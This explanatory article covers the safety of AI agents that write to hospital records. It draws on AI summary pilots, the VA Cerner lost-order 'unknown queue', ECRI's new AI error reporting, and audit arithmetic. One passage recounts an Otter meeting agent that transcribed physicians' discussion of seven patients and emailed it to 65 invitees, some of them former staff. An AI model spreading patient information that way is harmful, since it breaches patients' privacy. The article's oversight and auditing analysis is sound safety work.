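At NYU Langone, a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions compared AI drafts of the hospital-course summary with physician-written ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in them. A hospital that measures quality by how much clinicians edit would therefore have wrongly concluded that the AI drafts were better.

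Another hospital pilot tested an agentic system that wrote its drafts overnight. Epocrates reports that missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%). Made-up content was rare (2%), and nobody reported a citation error. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the system wrote the draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes.

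The stale data in this hospital came from the schedule, not the model. A draft written at 02:00 can't include a potassium result from 06:00, however good the model is. When the doctor opens the draft, the software could search again and list everything filed since it was written, which would take a few seconds and need no model.

The health technology reporter Hughes quotes the researchers as concluding that such systems may be safe to deploy with appropriate guardrails. They had a doctor review every draft, so their conclusion doesn't extend to agents that save their own notes.

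### The 11,000 orders that nobody received

The clearest warning about writes comes from a system without AI. In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, to a new EHR from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to the VA inspector general's report *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022).

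A clinician who ordered a scan or a follow-up visit had to choose a location from a list, which included locations the software hadn't matched to that kind of order. If the clinician picked one of these, the system displayed the order as successfully entered but sent it to a holding area called the unknown queue. The clinic or radiology department never received the order, the clinician got no warning, and hospital staff couldn't see the queue.

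A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the switch, because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. The permanent fixes took much longer:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | The hospital starts using the new EHR |
| 28 October 2020 | The technician reports missing orders |
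| June 2021 | The VA starts to review affected patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner removes the unmatched locations from the list |
| February 2022 | The system starts to warn clinicians who choose an unmatched location |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the queue themselves, without waiting for Cerner's daily report |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue |

On that last date, the official in charge of the project said that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors checked this themselves the same morning.

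Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA reviewers assessed 1,286 events and found that 149 had harmed patients: 2 seriously, 52 moderately and 95 slightly. In one of the serious cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless man at risk of suicide went into the queue. Nobody scheduled the visit, and he later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

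The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of this, blaming data-entry errors and arguing that the radiology orders shouldn't count as unfilled. The inspectors replied that the old system had not let clinicians sign an invalid order, while the new one accepted it and reported success. They used the VA's own data on harm without independently verifying it.

An agent in that hospital would have had the same problem, because it would have picked a location from the same list and received the same confirmation. It would then have truthfully reported that it had placed the order. A read-back would have missed the error because the order was in the EHR, so the only way to catch it is to check later whether the scan or visit has been scheduled. The agent might also have done more damage than a clinician who picks the wrong location once, because it could pick that location for every patient until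 somebody noticed.

The VA's most reliable fix was probably removing the invalid locations, since it didn't depend on anyone reading a warning. Similarly, if an agent's tool offers only locations that can receive the order, the agent can't choose an invalid one. The 522 orders in June 2022 show why a hospital should still count what is in the queue every day after such a fix.

### Incident reports

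In 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, began accepting reports of errors by AI tools through its network for reporting medical device problems. Staff can report an error whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. ECRI says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often that output reaches patients.

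ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't provide an error rate because it counts people rather than uses of AI. The 35% who weren't sure may be its most useful result, since knowing about such errors is part of their job.

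There seems to be no public report of a hospital agent harming a patient by writing incorrect data to a hospital system. The best-documented incident with an agent in a hospital is a leak of patient information. Bettelheim recounts that in 2024, Otter's meeting agent joined an online meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

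The agent did what its makers had designed it to do, and no attacker was involved. The incident came to light easily because the agent sent the evidence to 65 people, whereas no one would be notified of a wrong potassium dose in one patient's record.

#### Why few reports don't mean few errors

An error becomes a report only if somebody notices it, realises that an agent caused it and takes the trouble to report it. Suppose a hospital's agents make 200 writes a day and 1% are still wrong after all checks and reviews, or 60 a month. If staff notice a fifth of these, trace half of those to the agent and report a tenth of the rest, the expected number of reports is:

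*60 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6 a month*

More than half of all months would pass without a report. These shares are guesses, but in any hospital some errors drop out at each step. According to TechTarget (2026), ECRI attributes the low number of reports on safety problems in general to complicated reporting systems and fear of blame. A clinician who approved an agent's wrong order has an extra reason not to report it.

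Reports also come late when the error is an omission. In the VA case, the diabetes patient had no appointment, so nobody could notice a missed one, and the doctor believed that the order had gone through. An omission by an agent would look the same to both of them.

A random audit is much more informative than a month without reports, which can't put a limit on the error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unseen. If a hospital compares 300 randomly chosen writes with what the record and the patient's care required, and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Stanford's audit of a tenth of sessions does this for summaries, but nothing similar seems to exist yet for orders.

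Audits and incident reports depend on knowing which entries an agent made. If an agent works under a doctor's account, its orders may look like the doctor's own, and an investigator will look for signs that the doctor was tired instead of a fault in the agent's search. The software should give each agent its own account and store the run number with every entry, so that anyone who finds a wrong order can look up the agent's other orders.
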